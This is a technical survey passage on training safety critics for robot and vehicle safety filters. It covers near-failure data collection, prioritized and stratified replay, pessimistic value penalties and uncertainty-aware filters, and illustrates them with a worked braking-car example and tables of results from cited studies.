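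When an episode ends at its time limit rather than in failure, the target for its last transition should still use the critic's estimate at the next state. Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would stay safe, which they acknowledge can bias the labels.

Chuang and colleagues trained a reachability critic that kept learning after a drop, which they defined as the object moving more than 30 cm from the hand. They also trained a filter adapted from a method called ResSafe. This filter learns corrections to the task policy's actions and earns a reward for each step before a drop. They had to end its episodes at the drop, or it would have kept earning rewards afterwards.

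Continuing an episode after failure is useful only while the motion still shows how serious the failure was. A humanoid lying on the floor can fill the replay buffer with thousands of nearly identical states, so the trainer may want to stop a few steps after the fall. If the simulator must stop at contact, the trainer can sometimes calculate how deep the failure would have gone. For the braking car with impact speed u, this depth is −u²/10.

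### Collecting data with the filter running

Chuang and colleagues filled their reachability critic's replay buffer with data collected while running a safety filter during training. Half of the simulated environments used a switching filter, and the other half used a gradual filter that moved the task policy's action towards the fallback action only as far as necessary. They aimed to train the critic on the same mixture of ordinary and corrected actions that would occur in use.

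This method supplies the task policy's actions near the threshold, which the bag-handling robot's buffer lacked, and the states that follow an intervention.

The drawback is that filtering reduces the data collected beyond the filter's threshold. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, in the extreme case where every episode starts in the safe set and the filter is perfect, no trajectory leaves that set. The buffer then contains no unsafe states.

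Chuang and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing new caution settings for every episode. Cautious settings scored each action by the worst part of the critic's predicted range of outcomes, and lenient ones by something closer to the average, so the hand came closer to failure in some episodes than in others. They also added random noise to the task policy's actions. The filters were far from perfect, so some objects still fell, which added examples of failure to the buffer.

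The table shows how the filters performed in simulation with a rubber duck, over 1,024 environments with 50 goals each. A goal counted as reached if the duck came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of the target pose.

| Filter | Goals with a drop | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 92.1% |
| Switching, most lenient setting | 9.4% | 90.8% |
| Switching, most cautious setting | 5.7% | 60.6% |
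| Gradual, a cautious setting | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| ResSafe | 4.5% | 91.3% |

The switching filter prevented drops only at settings that also blocked many goals. This suggests that the critic distinguished dangerous actions from useful ones poorly, although a weak fallback policy could produce the same pattern. The study did not train a second critic on data collected another way, so it is unclear whether running the filter during collection helped.

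For the braking car, the trainer could keep most of the benefit by running the filter in most but not all episodes. The trainer could also draw the threshold at random from a range that extends below zero, so that the car sometimes crosses the predicted boundary before the fallback policy takes over.

### Keeping the data balanced

Episodes that start near failure can be short, so a trainer who adds them should measure their share of the data in transitions rather than episodes. A car that starts 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s hits it after about 0.6 s, even under full braking. That episode gives six transitions, while an ordinary 20 s episode gives 200. If half of the episodes start this way, they supply only 3% of the data. Episodes that start on the boundary or just inside the safe set last longer and give the critic more information about where the boundary lies.

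Starting too many episodes close to failure can make the critic lose accuracy on ordinary states. A filter may then raise false alarms in normal operation, or miss a danger that earlier data had covered. Mixing old starting states with new ones, as BaRC does, or continuing to draw some uniformly protects against this. Changing the start distribution during training also changes the data the critic learns from, and *Safe Score Matching* describes learning an accurate reachability critic from such changing data as an open problem.

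Almost all of these methods depend on a simulator, because real machines are hard to place in a chosen state and expensive to break. Chen and colleagues, for example, pushed the real humanoid only to test the critic. Failures are easier to recover from with a robot hand. In Chuang and colleagues' hardware tests, when the hand dropped an object, someone put it back and the run continued.

A real car could learn about a wall without hitting one if the trainer marks a line on an open track, treats it as the wall and records how far the car travels past it. The car can then start close to failure, cross the line and keep braking, so the data include the correct negative values. This works because crossing the line does not affect the car's motion. A humanoid has no equivalent, because a safety harness that prevents a fall also changes the forces on the robot.

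## Replaying boundary transitions more often

Collecting a near-failure transition takes simulator time, but training may barely use it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), for example, trains a safety critic on uniform batches from its replay buffer. If a buffer holds 10,000 transitions from the braking car and 200 of them start in the band around the boundary, a uniform batch of 256 contains about five of those. Sampling band transitions more often raises that number without running new episodes.

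### Prioritized replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing each transition according to its temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the training target and the network's current output. For a state–action safety critic, the error is

δ = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) } − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state. The priority of transition i is p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps transitions with no error in play. The probability of drawing it is

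P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. A second version sorts the buffer by |δ| and sets p_i to 1 divided by the transition's rank, which makes this version insensitive to outliers.

Drawing some transitions more often changes the average that training minimises. To undo this, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight:

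w_i = ( 1 / (N · P(i)) )^β

Here N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and β = 1 gives the full correction. Schaul and colleagues divide the weights by the largest one so that they can only shrink an update. They raise β steadily to 1 during training. For the first version, they used α = 0.6 and an initial β of 0.4. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formulas to train language models.

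On 57 Atari games, this version raised the median score from 111% to 128% of human level and made learning about twice as fast. Those agents estimated reward, so the result is little evidence of where a safety critic's zero crossing would fall.

### Why the error is a poor guide to the boundary

A large temporal-difference error can occur far from the boundary. A car 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s has a true value of −39 m. If the critic outputs −30 m but gives the correct value for the next state, the target at γ = 0.99 is −38.6 m and the error is 8.6 m. Correcting this error would not change any decision, because the critic's output already has the right sign.

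When the earlier critic outputs zero instead of −0.5 m while the car brakes fully from 9.5 m, the first transition's error is only 0.095 m, all of it from the discount. With α = 0.6, the harmless transition is about 15 times as likely to enter a batch as this one. Replaying this transition would not help anyway, because its target is slightly above zero and the update would make the critic a little more optimistic. Residual-based sampling, the equivalent for equation-based solvers, was no better than uniform sampling on four of Park and Tu's five systems.

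Stored priorities can also become outdated. When the critic learns from a recorded crash, the target for the preceding transition changes, but that transition's stored priority does not. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the preceding transition's priority whenever a transition causes a large update. This suits a safety critic because its negative values have to propagate backwards from the failure one transition at a time.

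Error-based priority works better when the labels are correct. In a test on handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of five digits. A network trained with prioritized sampling, without information about the imbalance, performed nearly as well as one whose loss gave the rare digits 100 times the weight. A safety critic would have similarly reliable labels if they came from complete rollouts.

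Two papers on driving agents disagree about error-based replay priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses it because risk costs are almost always near zero, and uniform sampling underuses the rare spikes. It sets each transition's priority to a weighted sum of the reward error and the cost error. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) argues that error-based priority undersamples safety-critical segments, and samples transitions by a risk score instead.

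That score uses the reciprocal of the time to collision, among other indicators, and the reciprocal can rank a state inside the safe set above one on its boundary. A car 5 m from the wall at 5 m/s is one second from impact and can stop with 2.5 m to spare. A car on the boundary at 20 m/s is two seconds from impact, so the reciprocal gives it half the priority of the slower car.

### Priority by closeness to zero

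A more direct choice is to favour transitions where the critic's own value is near zero. Jiang and colleagues do this in their offline critic for emergency manoeuvres, where they weight each sample by

1 / ( |V(s)| + ε )

If ε were 0.5 m for the braking car, a state on the predicted boundary would get 41 times the weight of a state with a value of 20 m. The data came from more than 300 avoidance runs by professional drivers, about 35% of which ended in a collision, so both sides of the boundary were well represented. The learned safety set helped a driving policy reach its goal in all ten seeds instead of seven, but the experiments did not compare critics trained with and without the weighting. The closest measurement of the weighting's effect is still the modest gain from Derajić's weighted loss, which relied on correct labels from a grid.

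Weighting the loss and changing the sampling give the same emphasis on average, but weighting gives noisier gradients. Five band transitions with a weight of 20 count as much as 100 with a weight of 1, but the larger sample estimates the band's average gradient about 4.5 times as precisely.

Either way, the critic's errors affect how much weight each state gets in training, as they do when a sampler follows the predicted boundary. A state from which a crash is unavoidable, but whose predicted value is 5 m, gets one eleventh of the weight of a state on the predicted boundary, even if the replay buffer contains the crash that followed.

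### Separate buffers

Stratified replay avoids that problem by storing transitions in separate buffers according to outcome, such as safe, near-boundary and failed, and drawing a fixed share of each batch from every buffer. For their four-legged robot, Ju and colleagues keep one buffer for safe transitions and one for unsafe ones. They draw only 20% of each batch from the safe buffer, so old failures stay in training.

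Fixing the share of collision data in each batch also protects against having too much of it. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) points out that random driving early in training causes so many collisions that the agent can become too cautious. Its method draws half of each batch from episodes that ended in a collision and half from the rest.

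*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) varies the share as the system runs. A backup controller takes over when the system nears its safety limits, and the transitions it produces go into a separate buffer. The share of each batch drawn from this buffer grows with a score that is 0 at the system's resting point and reaches 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid inside the safety limits. In the simplest setting, the share equals the score, so at a score of 0.4 a batch of 256 would contain 103 such transitions. In an ablation on a simulated cart-pole, this sampling did better than a single buffer. However, the critic in that experiment estimated task reward. The score also depends only on the current state, so it resembles a margin more than a safety value.

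There is little direct evidence on how replaying boundary transitions more often affects safety critics. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor, under random pushes on flat ground. Their critic classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe and warned 30 steps before the fall, while SafeFall classified 17% as safe and warned 12 steps before. But the two also differed in their labels and losses, and only Ju and colleagues' critic was an ensemble. The paper also reports an accuracy of about 62% for both, which is too low to be consistent with those error rates. Ju and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the critic predicts, but not the 20% share. None of the works discussed here isolates the effect of prioritized or stratified replay on a reachability critic.

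### Priority by disagreement

Replay priority can also be computed from an ensemble of critics, without using the current error or the predicted boundary. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed such a priority in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* because error-based priority keeps replaying transitions with random outcomes, whose errors never shrink. They estimate how much of the uncertainty more training could remove and how much is irreducible noise, and base the priority on the ratio of the two. On Atari games, this performed better than both error-based priority and priority based on ensemble disagreement alone.

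Their estimate of removable uncertainty includes the ensemble's distance from the training target, so a transition can still get high priority when the critics agree on a wrong value. This helps only if the target is right. If all the critics output zero for states on the way to the wall, their bootstrapped targets are also close to zero, and the priority stays low. A band quota would still replay those transitions because their predicted values are near zero.

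### When to correct the emphasis

Suppose the trainer gives the 200 band transitions a 40% quota, so a batch of 256 contains about 102 of them instead of five. Each one then has a probability of 0.4/200 = 0.002 of being picked on a given draw, and its full importance weight is 1/(10,000 × 0.002) = 0.05. With this weight, the 102 transitions together count as much as the five did without the quota.

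| Correction exponent β | Weight of a band transition | Weight of any other transition | Band's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 2% |

Full correction still makes the band's contribution less noisy, but it removes the extra emphasis on the band. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes this loss of emphasis as the drawback of removing the bias. The usual schedule suits a safety critic poorly because β reaches 1 at the end of training, when training should be refining the exact position of the critic's boundary.

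In a deterministic simulator, a state–action critic can be trained without correcting for the extra replay of boundary transitions. Each state–action pair leads to only one next state, so replaying a transition more often doesn't change its target. It changes only how much weight each error gets in training, which is the intended effect.

When transitions are random, replaying some outcomes more often than others can bias the critic. Suppose full braking from some state usually leaves the car with a value of 1 m, but one time in ten the car skids and ends up at −2 m. The average is 0.7 m. If a quota for failures makes each skid ten times as likely to be drawn as each normal stop, the critic learns −0.58 m, which has the wrong sign. Error-based priority causes a milder version of the same bias, because the rare outcome has the larger error. With α = 0.6 and no correction, the estimate settles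 at about 0.39 m. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes this effect as a shift in the distribution of next states. Here it makes the critic too cautious, but if the rare outcome were better than the usual one, it would make the critic too optimistic.

The bias arises when the priority depends on what happened after the action. Priority by |V(s)| avoids it because every recorded outcome of the same state is equally likely to be replayed. A trainer with a random simulator can use a band quota without correction, but should correct for the bias when using error-based priorities or a quota of failed transitions.

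Critics that output a probability need correction even more. If unsafe transitions are 10% of the recorded data but make up 80% of each batch, training multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 36. A state with a true risk of 5% would then get a predicted risk of about 65%.

Critics that evaluate a policy from states alone have a related problem, because their values depend on which actions the buffer contains. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts this error in order to keep old failures in the buffer, since failures become rare as the policy improves. This error is acceptable because the method uses the critic to guide training, not to certify safety.

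### Emphasizing the largest errors in the loss

Lee and colleagues leave the sampling of batches uniform in Contract2Reach and change the loss instead. In place of the mean squared error, they minimise a soft maximum over the B states in the batch:

L = (1/λ) log[ (1/B) Σ_k exp(λ e_k²) ]

Here e_k is the error at state k. As λ approaches 0, the loss becomes the mean squared error, and as λ grows, it approaches the largest squared error in the batch. The gradient weights each state k in proportion to exp(λe_k²).

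Lee and colleagues set λ to 50 for their larger systems, with batches of 131,072 states. If one state has an error of 0.5 and all the others have errors of 0.1, that state receives 55% of the weight. A safety critic needs a low worst-case error because this limits how far the zero crossing can move. The weights also come from the network's current errors, so they can't become outdated as stored priorities do.

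The loss has no term for distance from the boundary, though, so it favours the boundary only if the largest errors are there, as Lee and colleagues report for their solver. One faulty target can also dominate a batch, and λ has to suit the units of the value. For a car whose value is in metres, a single 1 m error would outweigh everything else at λ = 50. Lee and colleagues do not test the loss separately from the rest of their method.

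### Repeated transitions and stale priorities

With the 40% quota, each band transition appears in about every second batch, and each other transition appears in about one batch in 64. After 1,000 updates, the network has trained on each band transition about 512 times. The 200 band transitions may come from as few as five episodes, since a car that brakes along the boundary from 20 m/s produces 40 of them. A network can memorise the targets for these transitions without learning where the boundary lies between them.

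Lee and colleagues found that their network memorised outdated targets when every step fitted the whole buffer. They therefore use a quarter or half of the buffer per step and keep replacing its contents, so each stored state is drawn about 500 times before it leaves. Records in a fixed dataset are not replaced, and Jiang and colleagues' settings imply that training drew each of their 4.4 million records about 7,400 times. A trainer who holds back a few band episodes as a test set could see when the repetition starts to do harm and then lower the quota.

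Stored priorities go out of date because the standard method updates them only when it replays a transition. If the critic's boundary at 10 m/s moves from 5 m to 10 m from the wall, a transition at 9.5 m that once had a value of 4.5 m now belongs in the band, but its old priority may keep it out of training for a long time. Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus that grows with the time since the last replay. If priority is based on |V|, the trainer can periodically re-evaluate the whole buffer. With a million transitions, that takes as many network evaluations as about 3,900 batches of 256. Buffers sorted by recorded outcome don't need this, because the outcomes don't change when the critic does.

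### What replay cannot add

Schaul and colleagues treat the contents of the buffer as given. If no recorded car exceeded 6 m/s, a priority scheme can only change how often transitions from slower cars are replayed. Splitting the band quota by speed would show which speed ranges are empty and which hold only two or three transitions. A quota would repeat those few transitions thousands of times.

Replay counts can help decide what to collect next. Schaul and colleagues propose tracking how often each transition is replayed and steering exploration towards the settings that produced the most useful transitions. With a resettable simulator, the trainer could start new episodes from heavily replayed band states to collect different transitions in the same region. Regions with no transitions have no replay counts, so the trainer still needs uniform starts to find them.

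## Lowering the value of states the data do not cover

A trainer who has only a fixed dataset, or a robot that is too expensive to crash, may be unable to collect the missing transitions. The trainer can still lower the critic's values where data are scarce, so that unknown states no longer look safe. This pessimism removes false-safe states without adding information about where the boundary lies, and it also rejects some safe states. How many it rejects depends on how well the trainer can tell which states the data cover.

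### A penalty that grows with distance from the data

The critic trained on speeds up to 6 m/s continues in a straight line above that speed, so its output there is too high by (v − 6)²/10 metres. Suppose the trainer subtracts a penalty proportional to the excess speed:

penalised value = critic's output − κ(v − 6), for v above 6 m/s

At 9 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the critic outputs +0.6 m, although the true value is −1 m. With κ = 0.4 the penalty is 1.6 m, which lowers the output to the true value. At 20 m/s the same κ is far too small, as the table shows.

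| κ | Zero crossing at 10 m/s (true: 10 m) | Zero crossing at 20 m/s (true: 40 m) | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 m | 20.4 m | 34% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 10 m | 26 m | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12.4 m | 34.4 m | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 1.4 | 14 m | 40 m | 0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 16.4 m | 48.4 m | 0% | 14% |

At κ = 1.4 no false-safe states remain, but a car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s now gets a value of −2 m, although it could stop with 2 m to spare. The penalty still keeps 94% of the safe set, compared with 59% for a single raised threshold.

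A trainer without the true values has to estimate κ. One way is to hide a whole region of the data and test a second critic there. Hiding random transitions would not work, because they have close neighbours in the training set. A second critic trained on speeds up to 4 m/s and checked at 4–6 m/s has a largest error of 0.4 m, at 2 m/s beyond its training range, which suggests κ = 0.2. For the original critic, this value is large enough up to 8 m/s, but at 10 m/s the penalty would be 0.8 m and the error is 1.6 m. The test therefore supports the penalty only as far beyond the data as the hidden region extended, here 2 m/s, and the cautious choice is to reject everything farther out.

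Knowing the physics can extend the range. If the trainer knows that the slope of V changes by at most c for each extra metre per second, the extrapolation error is at most c(v − 6)²/2. For the braking car, c is 0.2, and a penalty of this form removes the error without rejecting any safe states.

The right penalty size also depends on where the penalty is subtracted. The formula above subtracts it once, from the finished critic's output. Training on simulated or predicted transitions can instead subtract it from every target, and the penalties then add up along the trajectory. Braking from 10 to 6 m/s takes eight steps of 0.1 s, and the excess speeds over those steps sum to 18 m/s. With κ = 0.4, this would lower the value by about 7.2 m instead of 1.6 m.

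Some methods adjust the strength of the penalty during training. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) sets a ceiling on a reward critic's average value for unsafe and unfamiliar actions. It enforces the ceiling with a primal–dual method, which strengthens a penalty while the average is above the ceiling. For a safety critic, the obvious ceiling would be at or just below zero, but even with an average below zero, the critic can still rate some unsafe states as safe.

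### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (2020) penalises actions instead of measuring distance. Its simplest form adds the critic's values for chosen actions at recorded states to the training loss, so training lowers those values. Choosing the actions with the highest values targets overestimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, with a suitable penalty weight, the resulting value is a lower bound on the true value of the current policy.

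A common version also pushes the values of recorded actions up:

penalty = α × average over recorded states of [ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ]

Conservative safety critics, also from 2020, apply the idea to predictions of future cost by biasing them upwards. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a generative model of the recorded actions to detect unfamiliar ones, then trains the cost critic to rate those as unsafe.

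These penalties lower the value of actions missing from the data, but only at recorded states. If the buffer contains cars at 10 m/s but none that coasted, the penalty lowers the value of coasting at that speed. If no recorded car exceeded 6 m/s, the buffer has no state at 10 m/s where the penalty can be applied. The penalty may still discourage the policy from accelerating beyond 6 m/s, but it gives no reliable warning if a downhill slope pushes the car past that speed.

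The version with the second term can create false-safe states. Suppose a car can no longer avoid a wall, and the true values are −0.1 m for full braking and −0.3 m for coasting. The recorded driver braked nine times out of ten. With α = 1 and half the squared error as the rest of the loss, the learned values settle at about +0.02 m for braking and −1.34 m for coasting. The state's value is the larger of the two, so it rises from −0.1 m to about +0.02 m and the unsafe state is classified as safe.

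The penalty would not change a reward-maximising agent's choice, since braking still ranks above coasting, but a safety critic also needs zero to be in the right place. Seo and colleagues make the general point that the penalty biases the values, so zero no longer marks the edge of the unsafe set. When they tested conservative Q-learning as a safety filter, they had to choose a new threshold using separate calibration data.

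Tayal et al. and Jiang et al. instead use expectile regression, a weighted fit to recorded actions. Its parameter τ determines how close a state's value is to that of its best recorded action. If half the recorded actions at a state have a value of −1 m and half +2 m, τ = 0.5 gives the average, 0.5 m, while τ = 0.9 gives 1.7 m. Raising τ makes the critic less cautious within the data but does not address states outside the data.

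### Taking the lowest of several critics

Training several critics and using the lowest output is simple, and many algorithms already train two. But this lowers values only where the critics disagree, so errors they share remain.

Suppose an ensemble's outputs at 9 m and 10 m/s are normally distributed with a mean of +0.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The lowest output then averages +0.43 m with two critics and +0.14 m with ten. It takes nearly 30 critics to bring that average down to zero, which is still 1 m above the true value of −1 m.

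Taking the minimum over two critics also left many errors in a reachability critic trained on fixed datasets. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that uses the more cautious of two safety critics. On three simulated tasks, the critic had accepted the executed action at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Some of those violations may still have been avoidable after the accepted action, since the label depends on what the policy did next.

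### Capping the value at the margin

The true safety value V can never exceed the current margin ℓ, so a designer can build V ≤ ℓ into the network, for example by having it output a non-negative amount to subtract from ℓ. This rules out some absurd values. For a car 1 m from the wall, a critic that would otherwise output its average training target of 23.8 m everywhere can output at most 1 m.

The cap, like the minimum in the recursion, cannot make the value of a false-safe state negative. A critic that outputs V = ℓ satisfies the cap but classifies every state between the constraint edge and the safe-set boundary as safe.

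*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* combines the cap with the condition that its search for violations enforces. Training makes the claimed safe set as large as that condition allows, so the set is meant to grow towards the true safe set without exceeding it. This cautious approach reverses the usual optimistic default, but it requires known dynamics.

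### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, makes unfamiliarity part of the failure set. It works with a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how actions change it. The method has five steps:

1. Train several additional networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. Each outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance.
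2. Measure their disagreement u as the entropy of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect, such as sensor noise, and leaves the uncertainty that comes from missing data.
3. Set a threshold ε using held-out trajectories. In the car experiments, the researchers took the 95th percentile of u within each of 500 trajectories, sorted the 500 results and used the 476th smallest.
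4. Replace the margin with min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }, which is negative whenever u exceeds ε. Here κ sets how severe an unfamiliar prediction counts as.
5. Train the critic and fallback policy on the world model's predictions, using the discounted safety equation with the new margin.

Because the safety value is the worst margin over the future trajectory, a state counts as unsafe if every way of avoiding the known failures passes through unfamiliar transitions. The fallback policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions. If even the fallback action is too uncertain at run time, an optional rule stops the robot so that a person can take over.

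The threshold ε limits false alarms. With at least 95% probability, no more than 5% of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same source exceed ε. The calibration does not limit how many dangerous transitions fall below ε, because the calibration data contain only familiar transitions.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated steered car whose true safety value they could compute on a grid. In one experiment, none of the 1,000 training trajectories contained a failure, yet the critic accepted only 4.9% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 increased the accepted share of unsafe states to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced that share to 3.3%, but also reduced the accepted share of safe states to 85%. Setting ε slightly too high can therefore do much more harm than setting it slightly too low.

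Another experiment varied the coverage directly by combining 1,000 expert trajectories that never became unsafe with different numbers of random ones, some of which failed. The researchers compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier method by Nakamura and colleagues that ignores uncertainty. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the critic classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

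| Random trajectories | Unsafe share of the data | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Pessimism helped most when the data lacked failures and made no difference once the data covered them. With 50 random trajectories, it cut the share of unsafe states accepted from 30% to 5%. However, the researchers used the car's true position to switch the penalty off when it drove out of the mapped area, which was safe but unfamiliar. A real robot may not have that information.

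A harder simulated task required a robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe without step 2's subtraction | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
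| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Counting ordinary randomness as ignorance prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe.

In the braking example, if the uncertainty crosses ε at 6 m/s, the cutoff treats every faster state as a failure. This includes a car 45 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which could stop with 35 m to spare. The critic would reject 60% of the true safe set, whereas the distance penalty with κ = 1.4 rejects 6%. The cutoff's advantage is that it needs no estimate of how quickly the critic's error grows.

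### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

*When World Models Lie* tests what happens when a robot's surroundings no longer match its world model. In one simulation, a steered car enters a slippery zone that makes it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks stayed close together, and the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The inputs still resembled the training data, even though the networks' predictions had become wrong.

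A filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also failed. It becomes more cautious when the critic's value exceeds the critic's bootstrapped target, but in the slippery zone this did not happen for several steps because the value and the target came from the same wrong model. The filter's run-time check therefore has the same weakness as the Bellman error.

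*When World Models Lie* instead measures the model's mistakes directly. At every step, the filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that value. The filter is therefore cautious only when recent predictions have been poor or when it has not yet seen many errors.

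The radius adapts to a target miss rate of 20%, where a miss is a step on which the error exceeds the radius. Each miss lowers the setting that controls the permitted miss rate by 0.04, and every other step raises it by 0.01, so the changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Calibration trajectories set an upper limit on the radius to keep the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

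In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these shifts, but it often stalled the robot because the uncertainty kept crossing the threshold and triggering the fallback policy. The new filter completed the task most often and failed much less than the two remaining filters. It also left more attempts unfinished than under ordinary conditions, partly because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention, but unlike a failure, an unfinished attempt can be continued later.

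The researchers replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. UNISafe and the new filter both rescued many of the failures in which the arm jerked the tomato out. When images were delayed, the new filter rescued twice as many failures as the best competing filter. The search raised the computing time from about 17 to 40 ms per step, within the 67 ms that the 15 Hz controller allowed.

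The accompanying guarantee is weak over short periods. For a 100-step episode with the simulation's settings, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of steps. Even this bound holds only with 95% probability, and only if the episode resembles the calibration data. The method also responds to errors in predicted states, not to errors in the critic. If the model predicts the braking car's motion perfectly but the critic has learned only from speeds up to 6 m/s, the measured error is zero and the critic's false value of +0.6 m remains. UNISafe could detect that case if its networks disagreed at 10 m/s, so the two methods protect against different faults.

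### Varying the penalty with uncertainty

A uniform penalty can make a critic cautious everywhere and reduce the differences in its estimates that a policy needs to learn from. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which penalizes uncertain state–action pairs more heavily. The uncertainty score u estimates how much the critic's parameters would change if a training sample changed slightly. The penalty weight is log(1 + u), doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average.

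This critic predicts accumulated cost instead of the smallest future margin, so its results bear only indirectly on reachability. On six simulated tasks, it had a lower average cost than a conservative safety critic on five, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On a navigation task called CarGoal2, the researchers also compared the predicted costs with the true ones:

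| Measure on CarGoal2 | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| Average reward | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| Error in the cost's slope | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Error in safe–unsafe contrast | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The conservative critic got the contrast between safe and unsafe areas closest to the truth, but its slopes were the worst by far. Filters that adjust an action gradually use these slopes to determine which change makes the action safer.

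The printed loss function is puzzling, because minimising it raises the predicted cost of recorded actions and lowers that of random ones, the reverse of the usual aim. A separate refinement step may also account for much of the results, since costs were higher on all six tasks without it. That step gives the most uncertain samples new targets, interpolated from nearby samples where the critic's uncertainty is low. For the braking car, this could set the target too high. The nearest low-uncertainty neighbour of a state at 9 m and 10 m/s might be one at 9 m and 6 m/s, whose value is +5.4 m.

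### Retraining with fewer violations

Keswani and colleagues tested how FOCAL performs with reduced coverage near the boundary. For three simulated running robots with a speed limit, they kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost and retrained everything. A policy counts as safe if its cost is at most 10 per episode.

| Task | Average cost of retained trajectories | Return, full data | Return, reduced data | Policy's cost, reduced data |
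|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Hopper | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0 |

The policies stayed within the limit, and two of them lost much of their return. But the retained trajectories still exceeded the limit on average, so the critic was trained on many violations and the test measures only reduced coverage. Keswani and colleagues could not train on violation-free trajectories alone, because these made up less than 3% of each dataset.

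The zero costs are also weak evidence that the critic's boundary is accurate. FOCAL trains its policy to stay close to recorded actions, and the retained actions came from the most careful trajectories, so the policy might have been safe even with a poor critic. The paper reports no false-safe rates for the retrained critics.

FOCAL's margin function is also pessimistic. In this report's sign convention, it assigns +1 to every safe state and −25 to every violation. At the method's discount factor of 0.99, an unavoidable violation makes the exact discounted value negative up to 324 steps in advance, compared with 68 steps if violations had a margin of −1. The more negative margin therefore offsets much of the optimism that discounting introduces, but only along transitions that lead to a recorded violation.
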